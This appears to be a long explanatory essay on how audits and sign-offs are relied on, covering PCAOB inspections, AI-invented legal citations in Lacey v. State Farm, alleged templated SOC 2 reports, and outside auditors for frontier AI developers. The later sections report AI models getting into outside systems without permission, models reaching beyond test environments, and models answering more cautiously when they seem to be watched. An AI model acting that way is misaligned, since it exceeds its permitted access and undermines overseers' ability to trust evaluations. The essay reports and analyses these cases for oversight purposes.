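The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, tests audit firms by inspecting a selection of their finished audits. Its best-known measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. For the four largest firms, this share fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Ernst & Young's share fell from 37% to 5% over the same period.

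The improvement is too large to be chance, but either better audits or more lenient inspections could explain it. The blog post suggests that leniency is more likely. The Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced most of the board of the PCAOB, which it oversees, and cut the PCAOB's budget. The PCAOB also gave no explanation for the sudden improvement, although it had given one the year before. The post acknowledges that this is speculation, because the inspection process is confidential. The firms had already been improving, and if that trend had continued, the share would have fallen to between 14% and 17%.

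Inspectors still found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms after the Big Four, as Flook (2026) reports in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they also found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they inspected. This makes general leniency less likely, but doesn't rule out special treatment for the largest firms. To test for leniency, inspectors could regrade some 2023 audits without knowing the year. The audits haven't changed, so a better grade would point to a change in the inspectors.

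These rates also don't measure how often a firm's audits are deficient overall. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out that inspectors concentrate on selected engagements and areas of risk, so the results may not represent all of a firm's work. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, according to the PCAOB's (2026) report on Deloitte & Touche. The auditor may have reached the right opinion without enough evidence.

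### Pattern-learning, resentment and cost

Reviewers may learn to recognise the test instead of the errors. The covert tests that local staff ran at American airports were often poorly concealed. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that screeners did worse when an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports than they had in the local tests. In GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a screener said that colleagues often knew a test was under way because officials used the same bag every time. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that annotators can also spot gold questions that come up repeatedly.

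Planted errors can be useful even when they are imperfect. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that about a third of planted images had visible flaws or showed unrealistic situations, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. But in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers estimated that images with the threat oddly aligned with other items made little difference to the overall score. Without that flaw, the miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%. The clinic can avoid the repeated-bag problem by using new errors for each review. Having an AI agent write the faulty code would help it match the rest.

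Some engineers will resent a hidden test, and a careful one may feel insulted. It helps to state in every contract that the work may contain planted errors, without saying whether it does or how many there are. An engineer who knows there are five may stop looking after the fifth. The owner should also pay for the time spent on planted errors and show the engineer the list afterwards. Reviewers seldom learn what they missed, so a good engineer may find the list useful.

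The consequences should fit the strength of the evidence. An engineer who finds 70% of errors on average will still find ten or fewer out of 20 about 5% of the time, so one mediocre score doesn't justify a public complaint. How the test is run also matters. Airport screeners told the Transportation Security Administration that parts of their annual certification caused anxiety that affected their performance. The agency added practice runs and spread the test over the year, and staff at seven of the ten airports where GAO conducted interviews called the changes an improvement.

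The strongest objection for a small client is cost, which the clinic can reduce by planting errors only occasionally. Suppose the owner secretly rolls a ten-sided die before each review and has five errors planted if it lands on 1. If the test always exposes skimming, this deters it as effectively as the random rereadings described earlier, at an average cost of $25 instead of $400.

The savings from testing depend on whether the owner has to pay reviewers who fail. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of the available engineers are rubber-stampers and that being sure of a careful one adds $4,125 to the value of a review. An owner who tests every engineer will need two reviews on average to find a careful one. If the owner has to pay for both, the extra review and the two tests cost $4,500, which is more than the gain. The contract should therefore let the owner withhold the fee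 if the report mentions none of the planted errors.

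## Relying on a sign-off and passing it on to others

A lawyer who presents a brief to an American federal court certifies under Rule 11 that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, existing law supports its arguments. The lawyer's signature is therefore a sign-off on which the judge relies. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in California, a brief containing AI-generated research passed through two law firms before it was submitted, and apparently nobody at either firm checked the research.

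### From an outline to a court filing

Jackie Lacey was suing State Farm over its handling of an insurance claim, and wanted to see internal notes that the company said were privileged. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, meaning an outsider who handles part of a case for the court. In April 2025 Wilner asked both sides for a further brief on the dispute. According to his order of May 5, Lacey's brief went wrong in four steps:

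1. A lawyer at the firm Ellis George used AI tools to write an outline of the brief, including its legal research.
2. The lawyer sent the outline to a second firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning AI. The lawyers there didn't know how it had been made and didn't ask. They put the material into the brief.
3. The firms filed the brief on April 14. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited authorities did not exist, and several quotations were invented.
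4. That afternoon Wilner emailed the lawyers to say that he couldn't find one case and one quotation. About two hours later they filed a version without those two items, and thanked him for catching them. About half a dozen other AI errors were still in it.

Even the two corrections were careless. The lawyers replaced the invented quotation with a real sentence from the same decision but gave the wrong page for it. They kept a sentence about California courts' attitude but now cited an Arizona Supreme Court ruling to support it.

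Wilner learned that AI was involved only after ordering the lawyers to explain themselves under oath. He wrote that the brief had persuaded, or at least intrigued, him, and that he had looked up the decisions to learn more. The invented material had almost ended up in a judicial order. He found that the firms' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith", and thought the second filing was perhaps the worst part. The firms had to pay $31,100, most of it for his own fees. He also struck out the briefs and refused Lacey all the relief she had sought on the privileged notes. She was not at fault and paid none of the money, but she lost that dispute because of her lawyers' mistake.

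Checking a few citations would probably have prevented this. Nine of the 27 were wrong, so anyone who looked up five at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one bad one. That would have been a reason to look up the other 22, since they came from the same source.

Such filings now appear in the news regularly. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-invented material. It had more than 700 entries at the end of 2025 and passed 1,000 in 2026. Many of the people responsible were representing themselves. The entries are a tiny share of the millions of cases courts receive each year, but they include only inventions that a court noticed and wrote about.

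### Why each link assumes that another has checked

K&L Gates received what looked like a colleague's research, and lawyers don't normally expect a colleague to invent cases. But two firms can also skip a check that both know is worth doing. Suppose one brief in ten contains an error that would cost $10,000, and a check that would certainly find it costs $400. The check is worth $1,000 to a firm working alone. If each of two firms thinks there is a 70% chance that the other has already checked, its own check is worth only $300, less than it costs, so neither firm checks. Both are wrong about the other, and they will find out only if an outsider complains.

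Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. An emergency is very different from a citation check, but in both cases people act less when they think somebody else will.

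*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) discusses longer chains, in which A gives a task to B and B gives part of it to C. The paper is mainly about AI agents, but it borrows two ideas from research on human organisations. One is the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. If everyone in the chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding at the top spreads quickly to the bottom. The other is the "authority gradient", a gap in experience or status that can stop junior people from voicing doubts. For example, a new associate may not want to ask a senior lawyer whether the cases in an outline are real.

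As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose a recursive duty to verify, so that no one in the chain can excuse an error by saying they assumed someone else had checked. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B checks C's work and answers for it to A, who checks B's. If the clinic's engineer hands the booking pages to a subcontractor, the engineer has to check the subcontractor's review and answer to the owner for all of it.

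A duty to check doesn't ensure that anyone does, though. The lawyers in *Lacey* had one under Rule 11 and still didn't check. It is also unclear how much B must do. At the usual detection rate of 60%, a full and independent rereading by the engineer would cut the share of errors missed from 40% to 16%. Merely confirming that the subcontractor has filed a report would leave it at 40%. The owner could truthfully describe either arrangement as two levels of review.

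The duty also requires each link in the chain to be able to judge the next one's work. Tomašev and colleagues point out that some tasks are much harder to judge than others. Open-ended research, unlike a formal proof, needs either a trusted worker or expensive oversight. At the clinic, the chain ends with an owner who can't read code, so the last check has to be one that doesn't require it, such as seeing whether planted errors are caught or checking a sample of invoices.

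Finally, everyone in the chain may check their own part correctly while nobody checks how the parts fit together. Suppose the booking module moves an appointment by deleting it and creating a new one, and the billing module charges for every new appointment. The subcontractor passes the first module and the engineer passes the second, since each does what its description requires, but a patient whose appointment is moved gets billed twice. Someone has to be responsible for testing the whole system.

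### Reports for strangers

The clinic's system runs on a hosting company's servers, which the owner will never see. Instead of visiting, customers usually rely on a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, an independent accountant's opinion on a firm's security controls. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* explains that the reports give assurance to the customers of firms such as cloud providers and payroll processors. Most of these customers have never met the accountant, and the firm under examination pays for the report.

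Several companies now sell software that collects evidence for these audits and drafts the paperwork. One is Delve, a startup founded in 2023 that promised to use AI to make clients compliant in days. In December 2025 hundreds of its clients were told by email that a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports had been open to the public. In March 2026 DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous writer who worked for a client, published *Delve*, an analysis of the leaked files, and accused the company of faking compliance.

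The files included 494 SOC 2 reports. According to DeepDelver, 493 of them contained the same sentence about security software on the client's devices. All 259 Type II reports had the same test procedures and results, including one result that was missing a verb. Some drafts had blanks where the client's description, network diagram and signature should go, but already contained the auditor's tests, results and final verdict.

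In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies the accusations and maintains that it does not issue audit reports. It says that it gives clients a draft to edit, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It attributes the overlap to standard sets of controls and to templates that the auditors supply, and says that clients can choose their own auditor or take one from its network.

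Templates could explain why hundreds of companies describe their controls in the same words, but they are a poor explanation for identical test results, which should depend on what happened at each company. For example, all 259 Type II reports stated that the client had made no significant changes to key staff during the period. If each client had a 95% chance of getting through three months without such a change, the chance that all 259 did is less than one in 500,000. The results could have been placeholders for the auditors to replace, and Delve's chief executive did describe the leaked files as drafts in an email to clients. The dispute therefore depends on whether auditors did their own tests before signing. DeepDelver alleges that they approved the drafts unchanged.

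No court or regulator appears to have decided that question. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" in a video on April 3. It also reported that the startup investor Y Combinator had removed the company, which one founder described as parting ways. Delve has since offered its clients free repeat audits by other accountants, which would help settle the matter if the clients published the results. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that, if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real testing.

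The accounting profession has responded without naming Delve. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC reports, has accountants inspect each other's firms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that SOC 2 audits fail those standards if a firm uses identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests instead of designing them for each client. Reading one audit file often won't reveal this, so inspectors who see warning signs may compare about five files. Someone relying on a SOC 2 report usually has only that one, and copied text in it looks normal.

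The AICPA has also warned accountants about business deals with the software companies. As Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) summarizes the warning, a SOC report is valuable only if the auditor independently decides its scope, timing, evidence and conclusions. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants who accept referrals may put their independence in doubt if they agree to unrealistic deadlines or if the software company has promised clients a good result. The incentives resemble those of the Gujarat pollution auditors, who depended on the factories for work.

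DeepDelver recalls that many large customers relying on the report never opened it and just ticked a box. Others asked for supporting documents, such as the results of a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. DeepDelver's company had only run an automated scan, so it couldn't provide them and lost several deals. The price also gave the client a reason to doubt the work. Delve lowered its offer from $15,000 to $6,000, which included a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if everything else had been free, that would have paid only $30 an hour for the test.

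A report can also affect people who have never heard of the firm that wrote it. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, confirmed a data breach that came through LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models (Nolan, 2026). According to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, one lawsuit over the breach also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve, which allegedly certified the maker's compliance. Nobody has shown that a better audit would have stopped the attack.

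### Reading a sign-off

A relying party who can't repeat the review can still read the report for six things.

| | In a SOC 2 report | In the clinic engineer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The AICPA's criteria, of which only those on security are compulsory | The fee rules, the twenty worked examples and the engineer's list of functions |
| Scope | The systems covered, often without those of the firm's own suppliers | Billing, booking, access, recovery and missing functions |
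| Dates | One day (Type I) or a period (Type II) | Version 1.0, and the dates of the review |
| Work done | Each test with its result, including failures | Test files, access logs and the record of a recovery from backup |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable | None, unless the contract sets one |
| Who may rely on it | The firm, its customers and others who know enough to understand it | The owner |

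Failures are easy to overlook because an accountant can give a favourable overall opinion and still list several tests that a control failed. A hosting company might receive a favourable opinion even though it left former employees' accounts open for weeks. That failure could matter more than the overall opinion to a clinic that stores patient records with the company.

Corporate Compliance Insights says that even a sound Type II report has never guaranteed security. It confirms only that specific controls worked during a set period. Lazzarotti, a privacy lawyer, advises companies to treat such a report as the start of a conversation with the supplier.

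The dates matter because a sign-off on AI-written software can go out of date quickly. Suppose a clean report on version 1.0 of the clinic's system leaves about a 9% chance of a serious defect, and the agent then makes ten changes a month, each with a 0.5% chance of introducing one. After three months, the chance that the system has a serious defect is about 22%, slightly higher than before the review.

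Accountants distinguish several levels of assurance, which a layperson could easily confuse. This table shows how an auditor might word each one after examining the clinic's billing.

| Level | Work | Typical conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Enough testing to make a wrong conclusion unlikely | "In our opinion, the system charges patients according to the fee rules." |
| Limited assurance | Much less, often mainly questions and comparisons | "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the system overcharges patients." |
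| Agreed-upon procedures | Only the tests that the client listed | "We ran the twenty examples, and all twenty amounts matched." |

The second sentence sounds almost as reassuring as the first, but a reviewer could write it after a fairly brief look. The third gives no opinion, so the reader has to decide whether twenty examples are enough. It may still be the most useful to the clinic owner, who chose the examples and knows what they cover. An engineer's "no serious problems found" is worded like limited assurance, but there is no standard for how much work the engineer must do before writing it.

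### Who may rely on it

Deloitte's report on Australia's welfare compliance system contained invented references. In its Statement of Assurance, the firm accepts no duty of care to anyone except the department that hired it. The department published the report, so a welfare recipient who has lost payments can read the findings, but would probably have no claim against Deloitte if those findings are wrong.

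Such wording is normal, for a reason that predates AI. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a bean seller hired public weighers, who overstated the weight. New York's highest court made them compensate the buyer because they knew the buyer would pay according to their certificate. Nine years later, in *Ultramares v. Touche*, the same court refused to hold accountants liable for ordinary negligence to a lender who had relied on a balance sheet they had certified. The accountants knew their client would show it to lenders, but not which ones or how much they would lend. Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote both opinions, feared that a single slip could expose accountants to claims of any size from anyone.

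American states now differ on when someone who didn't hire a reviewer can sue over the review, and in most of them a clear disclaimer makes such a claim harder. A bank that wants to lend against the clinic's software should therefore ask the engineer for a letter addressed to the bank. The engineer may refuse or charge extra because the letter creates a new risk, but the bank would learn more from either response than from a forwarded copy of the report.

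Passing on a sign-off also creates risks for whoever does it. An insurer's form might ask whether an independent expert has reviewed the clinic's security, and the owner might tick "yes" because an engineer tested who can open which records. If the insurer meant something broader, it could later refuse to pay a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a company's cyber policy because the company had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication (a second login step) throughout its systems. The company agreed to the cancellation. The clinic owner would do better to attach the engineer's report, with the exclusions on its first page, and let the insurer decide whether it answers the question.

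### Who pays when it is wrong

Suppose the engineer signs off on the system, it bills patients twice, and the clinic loses $50,000. To win a claim for professional negligence, the owner generally has to show that the engineer owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent engineer, and caused the loss by doing so. The missed defect doesn't prove negligence by itself, since even a careful engineer misses 40% of serious defects. The evidence required by the scope helps show whether the engineer met the standard. If the scope called for a test with a moved appointment and the files contain no such test, the owner has a good case. The owner probably has no case if the engineer ran every test and the defect appeared only on leap days.

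Suing an engineer is also harder than suing a lawyer or an accountant. American courts have mostly declined to recognise "computer malpractice", partly because programmers don't need a licence. The owner would usually have to rely on the contract, so it should require the engineer to use reasonable skill and care.

Many contracts also cap what the reviewer can owe, often at the size of the fee. With a cap of $4,000, the clinic would bear at least $46,000 of the loss even if it won its claim. A cap also weakens the engineer's incentive to review carefully. The engineer saves $1,200 by skipping the work that leaves no evidence. If a $4,000 payment is the only thing at stake, it takes a 30% chance of having to pay to deter the engineer from skipping that work. If the engineer would owe the full $50,000, a 2.4% chance is enough. But few freelancers would accept that risk for a $4,000 job, and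 many couldn't pay $50,000, so a large liability is worth little without insurance.

That insurance has become less certain. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims related to AI. Berkley's exclusion applied to almost any use of AI by anyone. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI errors, so a client may be able to buy separately what a standard policy leaves out.

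A broad exclusion could apply even to an engineer who used no AI. An insurer could argue that it applies because the clinic's loss arose from code that an AI agent wrote. A certificate showing that the engineer has $1 million of professional cover doesn't establish that the policy covers reviews of AI-written code, so the owner should ask to see written confirmation of this from the engineer's insurer.

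The company behind the AI agent is unlikely to pay either, because its terms of service usually disclaim responsibility for the output and cap damages at a small sum. The owner therefore bears most of the loss, and a regulator may also hold the owner responsible, as the FDA did with Purolea.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the human closest to it, even if that person had little control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged and the pilots had to fly by hand. Many accounts of the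 crash focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish pointed out that automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand.

A reviewer could end up in the same position. An engineer with 12 hours for 10,000 lines of billing code can't read it all carefully, but theirs is the only human name on the sign-off. The argument fits *Lacey* less well, because the lawyers there could have looked up all 27 citations in an afternoon. Wilner also declined to punish any individual, calling the affair a "collective debacle", and made the firms pay. A reviewer can avoid much of the undeserved blame by recording how much time the client allowed and what went unread as a result. A reviewer who leaves this out makes the review look more thorough than it was, and deserves some of the blame.

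### A handover record

A line at the top of the outline in *Lacey*, such as "AI research, citations not checked", would have given K&L Gates the information it needed. Work that several people have handled needs a slightly longer record, which should stay with the work.

Suppose that six months after the review, another clinic across town wants to use the booking and billing system. The owner could send this record with it:

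| Entry | The clinic's record |
|---|---|
| Work | Booking and billing system, version 1.0, with the fingerprint of its files |
| Origin | An AI agent wrote all the code from the owner's instructions (attached). The record names the product and its version |
| Reviewer | The engineer's name and contact details, 40 hours, with dates. Read the billing code first, then used a second AI model to look for more defects |
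| Standard | The clinic's fee rules and twenty worked examples (attached) |
| Findings | The system billed moved appointments twice. Repaired, and retested by the engineer |
| Not checked | The card company's service, privacy law, and use by more than one clinic |
| Changes since | The agent has made 14 changes. Nobody has reviewed them |
| Reliance | The engineer's report is for this clinic only. Others should ask the engineer |
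| Liability | The engineer answers for the items in the report, up to the amount in the contract |
| Recipients | Everyone who has received the system or the report, with dates |

The fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, is a short string of letters and digits that a program computes from the files. Changing even one character of the code produces a different string. The second clinic can compute the fingerprint of the files it received and compare it with that of the reviewed version, without understanding any code. If the two differ, the engineer's review doesn't cover the clinic's version. Here they will differ because of the 14 unreviewed changes, unless the owner sends the original version.

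The record may also show that a sound review is of little use to its next reader. If the second clinic charges for cancellations up to 48 hours ahead, the engineer tested billing against a rule that clinic doesn't use. The second clinic needs its own worked examples for billing, but it can reuse the backup results if it stores its data the same way.

The list of recipients makes corrections possible. When someone finds an error, the owner should look for other errors from the same source and then tell everyone on the list. The lawyers in *Lacey* removed only the two items that Wilner had asked about. If the double billing had been discovered after the handover, fixing it at the first clinic would not have helped patients at the second.

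Keeping the record takes perhaps an hour, but people can fill it in carelessly or falsely. Every entry should start as "not checked", so that someone has to change it and add a name and date. A template that starts with "passed" in every row would repeat the fault DeepDelver alleges in Delve's drafts. Recipients should also ask for the evidence behind an entry or two. In DeepDelver's account, some customers did this when they asked to see a penetration test that had never taken place.

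## Hiring outside auditors for AI developers

The clinic owner chooses the engineer, pays for the review and bears the loss if it is poor, so the owner has good reason to want a strict review. An AI company that hires an auditor to check its safety controls also chooses and pays the auditor, but much of the loss from a poor audit would fall on other people. If criminals used the company's model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients who had no say in choosing the auditor would suffer.

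Suppose an auditor finds a flaw that would take a month to fix, and the delay would cost the company $100 million. If the company ignores the flaw, there is a 1% chance of $20 billion in harm, of which the company would bear $5 billion through lawsuits and lost customers. Fixing the flaw prevents an average of $200 million in harm, but only $50 million of that would have fallen on the company. A company that counted only its own costs would release the model anyway, and would prefer an auditor who didn't object. It would still want to hear about flaws that are cheap to fix, so it has some reason to hire a capable auditor, but much less reason to let outsiders read the report.

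The public can't plant errors or order a second reading to test the auditor, as the clinic owner can. It is more like the people living near the factories in Gujarat, where the factories chose and paid the auditors who understated the factories' pollution. A government can choose, pay or supervise auditors on the public's behalf, but governments in the United States have only begun to do so.

### The White House accord

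On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord followed several incidents during testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments.

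The accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. The company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

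The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on December 3. By December 31, each will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor by December 31, before any auditing is done.

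These dates are also awkward because the auditors are due a month before the standards. An auditor who arrives early could point out what the standards lack, but would then be judging controls they had helped to design.

It is not entirely clear what the auditors will examine. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". The accord calls for a narrower assessment of whether the controls are operating as intended. If a company designs an alarm to catch 60% of a model's attempts to break into other systems, and it does, the alarm is operating as intended even though it misses 40% of the attempts.

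In *Schellman CEO*, published in *Fortune*, Desai (2026) criticised the accord for failing to define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise with either a rigorous audit or a superficial one. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments. Stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring such firms more work, which is a reason to be cautious about her call for accreditation "where appropriate". But readers can check her main criticism against the accord, whose clause on auditors contains no definitions. Desai also asks for disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' own work, which would constrain Schellman too.

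Neither the companies nor the White House appears to have answered this criticism directly. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the multiple layers of auditing and the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Neither man explained in these remarks what would disqualify an auditor.

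The best defence of the accord is probably that it is early. Under it, six companies could have outside auditors a year before any American law requires them, and detailed rules written now might lock in methods before anyone knows which ones work. The accord also leaves open turning its commitments into law. This defence would be stronger if the companies published what their auditors did, so that others could learn from it.

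### The Illinois law

Illinois passed the first American law to require outside audits of leading AI developers. The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026. Starting on January 1, 2028, the law requires audits of companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

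The text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is much more specific than the accord:

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, without a definition | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts on the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the result |
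| What the auditor examines | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Whether the company follows the law's rules on safety frameworks and public reports, and how good its internal controls are |
| Access | Not specified | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions. The company can ban copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read on site |
| Who sees the result | A committee of the board | The public and state officials see a redacted report, and the public also gets a summary |
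| Timing | Hire by December 31, 2026 | Every year from 2028, with publication within 30 days of receiving the report |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The company being audited writes much of the standard it is audited against. The law requires it to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it handles catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon. The framework must address ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the company decides where to set those thresholds. A company that promises to test its models "as appropriate" will find it much easier to comply than one that promises weekly tests, which departs from its framework if it misses a week.

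Companies also face penalties of up to $1 million for failing to follow their own frameworks, which makes vague promises more attractive. Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between policy and practice. That would benefit the public, but it gives companies another reason to prefer lenient auditors.

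The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Even a $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of the revenue of any company the audit rule covers. If a thorough audit cost $5 million a year, a company that cared only about money might find it cheaper to pay the fine. Few companies would openly skip the audit, since customers and investors would notice, but a company could buy a cheap one instead.

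The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law on frameworks and public reports. The duty to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in another section, so an auditor might examine how the company plans to respond to incidents without checking whether it reported past ones.

State officials also depend on what the company chooses to redact. The company can remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Some redactions are sensible, since it would be dangerous to publish a report that explained how to steal a model, but there is less reason to withhold the same page from the state's own security agency. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit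 right to see the full report, although the company must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a model, plus five years.

A federal system could eventually replace the Illinois requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a company can comply by following federal rules that Illinois officials have recognised as equivalent, but those rules must include independent audits. California and New York have similar provisions without that condition. The accord seems unlikely to qualify in its present form, because none of its four layers requires companies to report safety incidents.

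### Proposals for deeper audits

The audit in Illinois resembles a 2025 proposal by Aidan Homewood and colleagues. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, they considered how an outsider could check whether a company was following its own safety framework. They described minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of such a review, which differ in who does the review, what information the reviewer sees and how much the company publishes. They also acknowledged drawbacks, including the risk that secrets leak through the reviewer.

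*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, auditors examine a system for a limited time with limited access, much as in the outside tests that developers already commission. The highest level involves continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, so that governments could rely on it in a treaty. Accountants' levels of assurance depend mainly on how much evidence the auditor gathers, while these levels also reflect how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own claims.

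Readers would learn more from a label such as "level 1" than from "independently audited". An Illinois audit would be hard to place on the scale, though, because it gives the auditor confidential documents from across the company but doesn't require anyone to test a model.

In a September 12, 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He wanted others to be able to verify that companies were slowing the development of more capable models. The evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports several objections to the plan.

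Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko. The same criticism applies to the Illinois law, which guarantees access to "materials" but does not mention interviews. Embedded evaluators would meet the staff every day, but Chiodo worries that they would befriend the staff and find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Theories of collusion support this concern, since favours are easier to exchange in a long relationship. But an auditor who leaves after three months may only just have learned how the company works.

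The other dispute concerns redactions. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but Amodei says that it could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any such right defeats the purpose. That seems too strong, because some findings would help attackers if published. A reasonable compromise would let someone outside the company, such as a cleared official, read the full version and decide whether each redaction is justified.

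Even with better contracts, auditors might see better behaviour from a model than the public does, as airport officials did when screeners recognised the test bag. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for AI companies. Chiodo would sample what a model does when nothing indicates that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, so an audit probably needs random samples as well as tests designed to provoke rare failures.

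By December, Amodei was asking for mandatory audits with embedded evaluators and a 60-to-90-day pause before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Large companies can use expensive rules to keep out smaller rivals. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois reduces that danger because start-ups would be exempt from audits, but it doesn't stop large companies from influencing what the auditors check.

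The government could also license auditors. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea, according to DLA Piper. Licensing could exclude incompetent auditors, and the threat of losing a licence could discourage dishonest ones. But developers would still choose among licensed firms, so a firm could attract customers by being as lenient as it could without losing its licence.

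### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires companies to pay for independent audits of some AI systems, and the results have been poor. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit results and tell applicants about the tool.

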